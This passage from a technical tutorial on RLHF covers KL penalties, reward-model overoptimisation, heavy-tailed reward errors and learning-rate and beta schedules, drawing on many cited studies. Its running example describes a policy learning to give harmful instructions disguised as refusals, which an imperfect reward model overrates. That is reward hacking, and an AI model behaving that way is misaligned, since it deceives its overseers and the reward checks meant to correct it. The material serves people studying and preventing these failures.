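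The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They suggest that training makes the model better at using skills it already has, but they don't rule out a more superficial change, such as a better way of choosing its output.

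A coin-toss reward has $J=0$, so the noise equation predicts no average change. The equation treats each prompt separately and leaves out clipping, so it does not explain these gains. The gains were also unreliable. At the checkpoint with the 26.8-point average, four of eight runs accounted for most of the improvement, and across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. One successful run with a noisy grader could therefore be due to its seed or starting checkpoint rather than to any useful information from the grader.

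## Setting the KL penalty when the reward model is wrong in places

A reward model's numerical scores may be accurate for most responses but far too high for a few. Training favours high scores whether they reflect good responses or errors in the reward model, so the trained policy tends to produce responses with larger positive errors than the reference policy did. Developers use the KL penalty to limit this effect, and its success depends on how the errors are distributed.

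### Independent errors of moderate size

Write the measured reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. Suppose that under the reference policy both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, and that they are independent. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. Completing the square shows what this does to the true reward:

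$$-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}+\frac{v}{\beta}=-\frac{(v-\sigma_V^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma_V^2}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The distribution keeps its shape and its mean moves up by $\sigma_V^2/\beta$. The error moves up by $\sigma_X^2/\beta$ in the same way. Moving a normal distribution by $m$ costs a KL divergence of $m^2/2\sigma^2$, so the totals are

$$\Delta V=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\beta},\qquad \Delta U=\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

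With both variances at 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the KL divergence is 4. The measured reward rises by 4 but the true reward rises by only 2, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

At a given $\beta$, independent errors in the reward model don't change the true gain, but they move the policy further from the reference. At $\beta=0.5$, the true gain is 2 whatever the error variance, while the KL is 2 with a perfect reward model, 4 with an error variance of 1, and 10 with an error variance of 4. If a developer fixes the KL instead of $\beta$, the errors reduce the true gain. At a KL of 4, the true gains in these three cases are 2.8, 2.0 and 1.3.

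### When more optimisation makes the policy worse

In the Gaussian case, a smaller $\beta$ always raises the true reward, but real reward models can behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that true performance starts to fall if training against an imperfect reward model lets the KL divergence grow too far.

The phone prompt can produce such a curve. Suppose the reference policy refuses 40% of the time, gives plain instructions 59% of the time, and gives instructions disguised as a refusal 1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores refusals at 2 and plain instructions at 0. It scores the disguised instructions at 3, although their true reward is also 0. The table shows the optimal policy at different values of $\beta$.

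| $\beta$ | KL | Average measured reward | Refusals | Disguised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.83 | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.34 | 63% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.74 | 79% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.11 | 83% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2.36 | 2.58 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 3.00 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The measured reward rises with each row, so a developer who looked only at that number would choose the worst policy in the table. Refusals peak at 84.5%, when $\beta$ is about 0.63.

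The location of the peak follows from a general formula. Differentiating the optimal policy's average true reward with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}(V,U),$$

where the covariance is over responses from the optimal policy at that $\beta$. Weakening the penalty helps as long as better responses still tend to get higher scores among those the policy now produces. In the Gaussian case with independent errors, this covariance is always $\sigma_V^2$, so the true reward never peaks. On the phone prompt, it starts out positive because most bad responses are plain instructions with low scores. Once training has removed most of those, the remaining bad responses outscore the refusals and the covariance turns negative. It has the same role here as $J$ does for a pass/fail grader.

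The KL penalty protects best against reward model errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference policy gave the disguised instructions 0.01% of the time instead of 1%, the best $\beta$ would be 0.32 and the policy would refuse 99% of the time. But making the bad response a hundred times rarer only halves the best $\beta$, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of how rare the response is.

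### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study what happens when a few reward errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. Their main theorem is that if the measured reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$ there is a policy with an average measured reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

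The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of a reward above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and costs a KL divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}.$$

If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and the KL penalty levels off. If the tail is heavier, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

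For example, suppose rewards exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x$ above 1. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its responses raises the average measured reward by about 15, at a KL of 0.15. A policy that scores above 100,000 on 0.01% of its responses raises the average by the same amount, at a KL of 0.0024. If rewards followed a normal distribution with variance 1, an increase of 15 would require a KL of at least 112.

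If these extreme scores are errors unrelated to quality, the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A larger $\beta$ can't prevent it, because a policy can always get more measured reward with a smaller KL divergence, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum at any $\beta$.

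The theorem applies to language models because each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL will both grow, which would still allow real improvement. They worry more about methods that cap the KL or adjust $\beta$ to hold it at a target. Once the measured reward is large, a policy under a cap can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

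They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Because of independence, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ has no effect on the distribution of $V$. But the tails have to fall faster than every exponential, or no optimal policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough.

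Independence is a strong condition, and errors that average zero at every quality level can still break the result. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds an error with variance 4 to responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Almost every response with a very high score is then a mediocre one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. By the normal tail formula, it approaches 1 instead, but raising the threshold still can't improve it indefinitely.

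One study tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The study then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's sequences, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

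The search covered a tiny share of possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere. If tails are usually light, the overoptimisation reported in 2022 probably had another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, as with the disguised instructions, but acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 study may have had heavier tails.

Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. A pass/fail grader's reward is already bounded, and its noise moves the policy's interior fixed point, as in the noise equation with a KL penalty. Bounding has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward were clipped.

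### Early collapse in practice

Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) compared reward models of different sizes while developing two open reasoning models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, they report that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse early. The policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths stayed much more stable. The two reward models scored 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank known pairs correctly, so accuracy on a fixed set of responses was little help in predicting the collapse.

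Two of the three changes that Wang and colleagues recommend when a run shows signs of collapse are adding a KL penalty and averaging the loss within each response before averaging over the batch. Averaging over all tokens would give a 900-token response nine times the weight of a 100-token one, while averaging within each response first gives them equal weight.

The third change limits outlier rewards by standardising the scores within each group and then applying the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. Standardising alone limits an outlier. If seven responses score 0 to 6 and an eighth scores 100, the eighth standardises to 2.64. The other seven fall between −0.47 and −0.28, so their values give little information about which of them is best. The tangent lowers the outlier to 0.99 but leaves the other seven about as close together. If GRPO then standardises the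 shaped rewards again, as its usual formula does, the outlier returns to 2.63.

The table combines their two comparisons. The first three rows use a 7-billion-parameter policy and the last two an 8-billion-parameter one, so scores are comparable only within each group. Each row gives the best checkpoint before any collapse. Style control adjusts Arena-Hard scores for features such as length.

| Reward model | KL coefficient | Loss averaging | Bounded rewards | Step | Arena-Hard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
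|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.001 | By token | No | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | 0.001 | By response | No | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | 0.001 | By response | Yes | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | 0.001 | By response | Yes | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B | 0 | By token | No | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the 7B reward model, averaging by response and bounding the rewards extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. All three runs had the same KL coefficient, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed. Bounding the rewards raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score by two points, while the style-controlled and maths scores fell slightly. The extra steps may therefore have improved style more than substance, though differences this small could be noise.

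With the 72B reward model, removing all three safeguards did no harm, and the final recipe has no KL penalty. It instead limits the reward model's errors by restricting the training prompts. Wang and colleagues used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out maths prompts, which had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2% in early experiments.

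Even with the larger reward model, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9 during the same stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the IFEval drop mainly to overlap in meaning between the training prompts and IFEval's test prompts. They add that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities people like, which can conflict with strict constraints. Later training with rule-based checks raised the IFEval score above its starting level.

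### Penalising distance from the previous policy

PPO already limits each update by clipping, while the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these two limits increasingly conflict as the policy moves away from its starting point. They propose a single objective with two KL penalties, one toward the original reference $\pi_0$ and one toward the current policy $\pi_t$:

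$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)\Big).$$

Here $A$ is the reward minus the current policy's average reward on the prompt. The optimal next policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$, so each update starts from a blend of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$.

Repeating this update with a fixed reward shows what each penalty does. At the fixed point $\pi_t$ and the next policy are equal, which gives

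$$\pi\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}.$$

This is the ordinary optimum with a KL strength of $\alpha\beta$. The penalty toward the previous policy slows the approach, and $\alpha\beta$ determines the policy it reaches. On the phone prompt with a reward gap of 2, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the refusal rate goes from 40% to 83%, 93% and 96% in three exact updates and settles at 97%. If $\alpha$ is zero, the log-odds keep growing because nothing ties the policy to the original reference. If the reward model scores the wrong response higher, the same updates lead just as smoothly to the wrong policy.

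A larger language model judged responses to 1,000 helpfulness prompts. PPO with both penalties beat the starting model 88% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary PPO, and beat ordinary PPO in 59% of direct comparisons. He and colleagues also found that PPO with both penalties achieved more reward than ordinary PPO for the same KL, so the improvement doesn't come only from a weaker pull toward the reference. That comparison uses the reward model's own score, so it doesn't show that the method resists reward-model errors.

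A tighter KL penalty doesn't remove every source of instability. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to giving a long response a single score, which doesn't show what parts of the response deserve credit. Their method divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared their method with standard training and with methods that assign credit only to sentences or only to tokens.

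Under what the paper calls a stricter KL constraint, every method was steadier over the first 500 steps, but token-only credit still fluctuated most. The paper gives the constraint's value as 0.1 and lists a default KL coefficient of 0.15. A larger coefficient would normally mean a stronger penalty, so it is unclear how much stricter the constraint was.

The main runs also suggest that training runs with similar KL can differ in stability. Over the first 1,000 steps, standard training and the full method had almost the same average KL (0.0041 and 0.0042), but the PPO objective changed by 0.011 per step under standard training and 0.001 under the full method. The reported spreads were larger than those averages, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In a single run at a high learning rate, two other token-level methods moved steadily away from the reference while their reward fell below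 zero. Unlike overoptimisation, that failure is visible in the training reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up the score can't correct overoptimisation, so a response that the reward model overrates will still gain probability.

### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward and keeps the KL penalty. Before reinforcement learning, the method samples several responses to each prompt from the supervised model and scores them with the reward model. During PPO, it subtracts the average of these scores from the reward of each new response to the same prompt.

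Their theory covers pass/fail rewards. If the reward model has the same error rates for both policies on a prompt, the expected contrastive reward is

$$J\times(\text{share of good responses now}-\text{share in the baseline}).$$

If good responses score $J=0.7$ higher than bad ones on average, increasing the share of good responses from 40% to 60% raises the average reward by $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$. Shen and colleagues point out that prompts on which the reward model is unreliable have less influence when a baseline is subtracted from the reward. This is also true without a baseline, because subtracting one doesn't change the average difference $J$ between good and bad responses.

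Contrastive rewards subtract an average that depends only on the prompt. This leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't correct a reward model that scores disguised instructions above refusals. It can reduce the variance of the updates, much as subtracting the group mean does in GRPO. It may also change the effective strength of the KL penalty, because this version of PPO divides rewards by their running standard deviation. If differences between prompts account for three quarters of the variance, removing them halves the standard deviation, which doubles the remaining reward differences relative to a fixed penalty.

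In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, contrastive rewards won more comparisons with ordinary PPO than they lost. They won 32% and lost 15% on prompts that test harmlessness, and won 37% and lost 31% on a separate safety dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses, and people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent.

### Choosing beta

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer can't simply copy the 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* or the 0.001 from *Nemotron-Cascade*. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ on each prompt, which makes the effective strength $\beta\sigma$ in the original units. The penalty is then weakest on prompts where all the responses get similar scores, and the small differences between those scores may be mostly error.

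For independent errors, the Gaussian formulas give a starting point. Suppose the developer would choose $\beta_0$ with a perfect reward model, because staying near the reference has real value. Maximising $\mathbb{E}[V]-\beta_0\,\mathrm{KL}$ with the noisy reward gives

$$\beta=\beta_0\left(1+\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_V^2}\right)=\frac{\beta_0}{\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between true and measured reward under the reference policy. With equal variances, the developer should double $\beta$. In the first example, keeping $\beta=0.5$ gives a true gain of 2 and a KL cost of $0.5\times4=2$, so the trained policy is worth no more than the reference. Raising $\beta$ to 1 gives a gain of 1 at a cost of 0.5. Careful human scores for a sample of reference responses can provide an estimate of $\rho$, but errors in those scores lower the estimate and make the resulting $\beta$ too large.

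When the reward model's errors depend on quality, the developer needs to run checks during training. The developer can train with several values of $\beta$, have people score fresh responses from each policy, and compute the correlation between those scores and the reward model's. If the correlation is near zero, weakening the penalty further won't help, and if it is negative, the policy has probably passed its peak quality. With 100 responses, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1. As with $J$, the overall correlation can be clearly positive even when the correlation on a single topic is negative. It also helps to read the responses that the reward model scores highest, since a rare error may hardly affect the correlation until training has made it common.

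If the correlation is negative under the reference policy itself, every finite $\beta$ makes the policy worse, at least at first. A larger $\beta$ only limits the damage, so the developer should fix the reward model or leave out the affected prompts.

A large $\beta$ also preserves the reference policy's faults, because the penalty keeps rare answers rare whether they are harmful or correct. Suppose the reward model correctly favours refusing three prompts, each by a reward gap of 2, and the reference policy refuses them 40%, 5% and 0.1% of the time. At $\beta=0.4$, the optimal policy refuses them 99%, 89% and 13% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the rates are 83%, 28% and 0.7%.

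## Lowering the learning rate and other schedules

The reward and the KL penalty determine the point where training settles. Each update also carries noise from the particular prompts, responses and labels in its batch, and the learning rate determines how far this noise keeps the final weights from that point. Developers often lower the rate during a run to bring the weights closer, but doing so doesn't change the point itself.

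### The noise floor in one parameter

Let $x$ be the distance between a parameter and its fixed point. Each step pulls $x$ back toward zero with strength $h$ and adds a random error $\xi_t$ with mean 0 and variance $s^2$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(h\,x_t+\xi_t).$$

A step multiplies the existing deviation by $1-\eta h$ and adds fresh noise with variance $\eta^2s^2$. Once the spread stops changing, its variance $V$ satisfies

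$$V=(1-\eta h)^2V+\eta^2s^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{\eta\,s^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)}.$$

With $h=s=1$, the noise floor is 0.053 at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.01. If $\eta h$ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the parameter diverges.

Suppose $x$ is the log-odds of refusing the phone prompt, measured from a fixed point at 83% refusals. At a learning rate of 0.1, one standard deviation either side of the fixed point covers refusal rates from 80% to 86%, compared with 82% to 84% at a learning rate of 0.01.

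If the noise has a mean of 0.5 and its variance stays at 1, the average update is zero where $hx+0.5=0$. At every stable learning rate, $x$ therefore settles around −0.5, and the policy refuses about 75% of the time. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the average squared distance from the correct point only from 0.303 to 0.255, because 0.25 of it comes from the bias. The lower rate also takes about 460 steps instead of 44 to cover 99% of the distance to the wrong point. A short run at a low rate can therefore look better only because it hasn't reached the wrong point yet, much as with early stopping.

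Most language-model training uses the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. When noise dominates the gradient, this division makes $V$ roughly proportional to $s$ instead of $s^2$. Lowering the learning rate still lowers the floor without removing the bias.

### The Robbins-Monro conditions

In 1951, Robbins and Monro showed that a noisy procedure like this can converge exactly if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The usual conditions are

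$$\sum_t \eta_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2<\infty.$$

Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, the parameter can travel any distance. The finite sum of their squares limits the total noise that the steps add. A constant rate breaks the condition on the squares, while a rate that halves every 100 steps shrinks so fast that the parameter may stop short of its target. A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions. In the one-parameter example with $h=1$, it makes $x$ equal to minus the average of all the errors so far, so the variance of $x$ after 1,000 steps is 0.001. If the errors have a mean of 0.5, $x$ converges to −0.5.

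The theorem also needs assumptions that language-model training often breaks. The objective has to stay fixed, but it changes when a developer retrains the reward model, replaces the reference policy or lowers $\beta$ during the run. The gradient errors have to average to zero, which they don't when labels are biased or answer keys are wrong. The loss also has to pull the parameters toward a single finite solution. DPO on one label per pair has no finite minimum, and the noise equation for GRPO has fixed points at both 0% and 100% bad responses. DPO on many independently flipped labels comes closest to meeting the assumptions, but it still converges to the preferences in the flipped data. Real runs also end after a finite number of steps, so the conditions are more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing an exact schedule.

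### How much late noise each schedule leaves

Developers mostly choose among a constant rate, a linear or cosine decay over the whole run, and warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it near the end. Many schedules also begin with a warmup, a short period in which the rate rises.

The table shows the results of applying these schedules to the one-parameter example for 1,000 steps, without warmup and with a peak rate of 0.1 unless stated. The last column gives the share of the initial error that remains for a second parameter with a much weaker pull, $h=0.01$.

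| Schedule | Variance at the last step | Initial error left in the slow parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 | 0.053 | 37% |
| Constant at 0.01 | 0.005 | 90% |
| WSD, linear decay over the last 200 steps | 0.010 | 41% |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.0044 | 61% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 0.0036 | 61% |
| Cosine decay to 15% of the peak | 0.008 | 56% |

The cosine schedule leaves slightly less noise than the linear one because its rate flattens near zero at the end. WSD leaves more than twice as much noise as either, but it makes much more progress on the slow parameter. Every decaying schedule learns faster than a low constant rate for a similar amount of final noise.

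Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, analyse the same trade-off in kernel regression, where a model learns weights on fixed features. They write the error after $k$ steps, up to constant factors, as

$$S(t_k)+\sum_{j<k}K(t_k-t_j)\,\eta_j^2,$$

where $t_k$ is the sum of the learning rates so far. $S$ is the error that remains because the model hasn't finished learning. Step $j$ adds noise in proportion to $\eta_j^2$, and $K$ gives the share of it that later training hasn't yet erased. Late noise does the most damage because little training remains to erase it.

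The best schedule depends on how hard the target is to learn. If it is easy, the learning rate should fall from the start. If it is hard, the learning rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and then fall, as in WSD. Li and colleagues also prove that the decay has to scale with the length of the run. Lowering the learning rate at fixed step numbers, regardless of run length, gives slower improvement as runs get longer. They assume noise with a mean of zero and a constant size, so these results cover only random label errors.

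Pretraining experiments suggest that a schedule's effect can be predictable. In *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to loss curves from cosine schedules and used it to predict the curves under WSD. They also predicted cosine curves from WSD ones. The average error was below 1% for models with 50 million to 500 million parameters. Under WSD, the loss typically drops sharply once the rate starts to fall, as the one-parameter example suggests. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because the policy generates its own training data, so the noise changes as the policy does.

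### Halving the rate after responses get longer

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a schedule in reinforcement learning, concerns a numerical error. Most training systems generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two perform arithmetic in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same response. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that this mismatch grew during training and that accuracy collapsed at about the same time.

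Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 300 steps. The size of the gradient rose before the collapse, although it should have fallen as the model learned the training data. They take this as a sign that noise had come to dominate the gradient.

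Their case for a lower rate rests on a standard bound. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the expected reward $R$, $b$ the bias of the estimated gradient and $v$ its variance. If $L$ limits how quickly the true gradient can change, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R]\;\ge\;\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\,g\cdot b-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(v+\|b\|^2\big).$$

When $\eta$ is small, halving it roughly halves the progress term on the left, halves the bias term in the middle, and cuts the noise penalty on the right to a quarter. The balance between progress and bias therefore doesn't change. If the bias points against the true gradient and is larger than it, training makes the policy worse at any small learning rate, though more slowly at a lower one.

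Longer responses make the mismatch worse because small differences accumulate from token to token. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length. In their runs, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. That raises this bound nine- to sixteen-fold, though the actual bias may grow much less.

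They use this surge to time the schedule:

1. Train at the full rate and note the step at which response length surges.
2. Multiply that step number by about 1.8 to get the decay period.
3. Halve the rate each time a decay period passes, until it reaches a tenth of its initial value.

The 4-billion-parameter model's response length surged near step 110. Decay periods of 125 and 204 steps both prevented the collapse, with 204 slightly better, while 250 steps only postponed it. The larger model's response length surged near step 90, and it did best with a decay period of 160 steps. With 204 steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems declined. With their best periods, both models reached a higher peak accuracy than with a constant learning rate, and the mismatch stayed low.

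A constant rate of $10^{-7}$ also kept the mismatch low, but learning was much slower. Corrections based on importance sampling, which reweights responses by the ratio of the two probabilities, mostly delayed the collapse and then failed more completely. Of these corrections, only token-level TIS prevented the collapse, and adding the schedule raised accuracy further. Switching to FP16, a number format with finer resolution, didn't prevent it.

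On the smaller model, the surge came almost 200 steps before the collapse. But Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.8 using the same two models for which they report success, and both models come from one family. They argue that fixed schedules don't suit reinforcement learning because the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to when the rate should fall. Their evidence is that training on a quarter of the data didn't make the collapse happen sooner. However, they didn't test a linear or cosine schedule.

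Response length can also rise for other reasons, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*, where the policy wrote longer answers because a small reward model overrated them. Halving the learning rate would slow that change without correcting the reward. The numerical mismatch is an unusual bias because it seems to depend on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where small arithmetic differences have larger effects. If so, a lower rate prevents the mismatch from growing.

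### A collapse at a constant rate

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, report another collapse when training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. They used QuanTA, an adapter that leaves the original weights frozen and trains about 35 million new ones. With a constant learning rate, the training reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. They then switched to a cosine schedule, with a warmup over the first 10% of steps and a final learning rate at 15% of its peak, and report that this avoids the collapse.

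The published curve covers only one model, one adapter and one dataset, with batches of 64. According to the main text, constant rates caused immediate collapse with every training method, but the curve shows about 200 steps of progress before collapse. The peak rate in these experiments was $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate Zhang and colleagues used. The cosine schedule also lowers the average rate to a little over half the peak, so a lower constant rate might have worked too.

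Kazakov and Javat don't claim that cosine decay is always best. They cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which constant learning rates were stable with large batches. The one-parameter formula may explain this, because quadrupling the batch size cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which lowers the noise floor about as much as cutting the learning rate to a quarter would.

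Learning rate decay didn't make every run stable. Under the same cosine schedule, Kazakov and Javat also trained LoRA adapters, which represent each weight change as a product of two thin matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. Accuracy on hard maths problems was 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches didn't fix the low accuracy at high ranks.

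The schedule also didn't make results consistent across seeds. Three runs with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, scored 84.0%, 76.6% and 62.5%. Three runs that trained all the weights scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%. The schedule had already reduced noise late in training, so that noise is unlikely to be the main source of this variation. Early differences in what the policy samples could lead to different outcomes.

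### The case for a constant rate

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives two reasons to keep the learning rate constant in reinforcement learning: developers don't know in advance how long a run will last, and the usual rate of about $10^{-6}$ is already small.

Linear and cosine schedules are a problem when the run's length is unknown. A linear schedule planned for 1,000 steps has only halved the rate if the developer stops at step 500, and it reaches zero at step 1,000 even if the policy is still improving. WSD mostly avoids this problem because the developer can hold the rate constant and start the decay once progress slows. However, it does not prevent a collapse during the constant phase, such as the one in *Structure Over Scale*.

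A small learning rate is only weak evidence that training will be stable. With AdamW, a rate of $10^{-6}$ moves a typical weight by at most about a millionth per step, but the effect depends on how sensitive the model is to such changes. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Precision* collapsed at this rate. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) reports that a peak rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, with linear decay to zero, was necessary for stability when rewards applied to individual tokens.

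Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, training small models on maths problems with GRPO and 24 seeds per setting. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they compared a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a constant rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and a linear decay from $2\times10^{-6}$ to zero. The decaying schedule has the same average rate as the lower constant one, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of timing. In the one-parameter example, the same change, from a constant rate of 0.1 to a linear decay from 0.2 to zero, would reduce the final variance from 0.053 to 0.006.

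The higher constant rate lowered final accuracy by about three points. The decaying schedule learned as quickly at first and avoided that loss. Its advantage over the lower constant rate was probably much smaller. The decaying schedule ended 0.5 points below a method that selects training problems of medium difficulty, and that method had beaten ordinary training at the lower constant rate by 0.8 points across 60 seeds. The gain from decay would then be a few tenths of a point. Late noise therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly at $10^{-6}$ in this setting and much more at twice that rate.

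The best constant rate also varies between models. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate to $2\times10^{-6}$ raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Comparing a decaying schedule with one untuned constant rate could easily make a better average rate look like a benefit of decay.

### Schedules for beta

Unlike lowering the learning rate, lowering $\beta$ during training moves the fixed point. In the earlier example with disguised instructions, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 removes almost all refusals if training reaches the new optimum. A $\beta$ schedule can therefore start with a safe penalty and still end with a policy that exploits the reward model.

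*ReToolSQL* (2026) tested a stepped schedule for the penalty coefficient $\beta$ on a small Gemma 4 model that learned to write database queries. The coefficient was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Greedy accuracy was 2.09% better than with no penalty. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 with no penalty, so the schedule kept more variety in the model's responses. The experiment shows that an early penalty can help, but it doesn't show that lowering the penalty was better than keeping it, because no run used a constant positive $\beta$.

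*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a falling penalty with a fixed one. It divides the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by the iteration number, so the penalty is half as strong in the second iteration as in the first, and a third as strong in the third. This clearly improved on a fixed $\beta$ but didn't match reference resets, which keep $\beta$ fixed and make the latest policy the new reference after each iteration.

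In theory, both methods have the same target. After $i$ complete iterations, each gives

$$\pi_i\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{i\,r/\beta}.$$

On the phone prompt with a reward gap of 2 and $\beta=1$, both reach refusal rates of 83%, 97% and 99.6% after one, two and three iterations. The difference in practice must therefore come from the training path or from iterations that stop before converging. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near responses on which the reward model has been reliable.

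*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) lowers $\beta$ in proportion to a cosine learning rate. It argues that with a fixed $\beta$, the penalty eventually balances the reward and holds the policy in place, whereas a falling $\beta$ lets the policy keep moving. This helps only if the reward becomes more reliable as training continues, and an imperfect reward model probably becomes less reliable.

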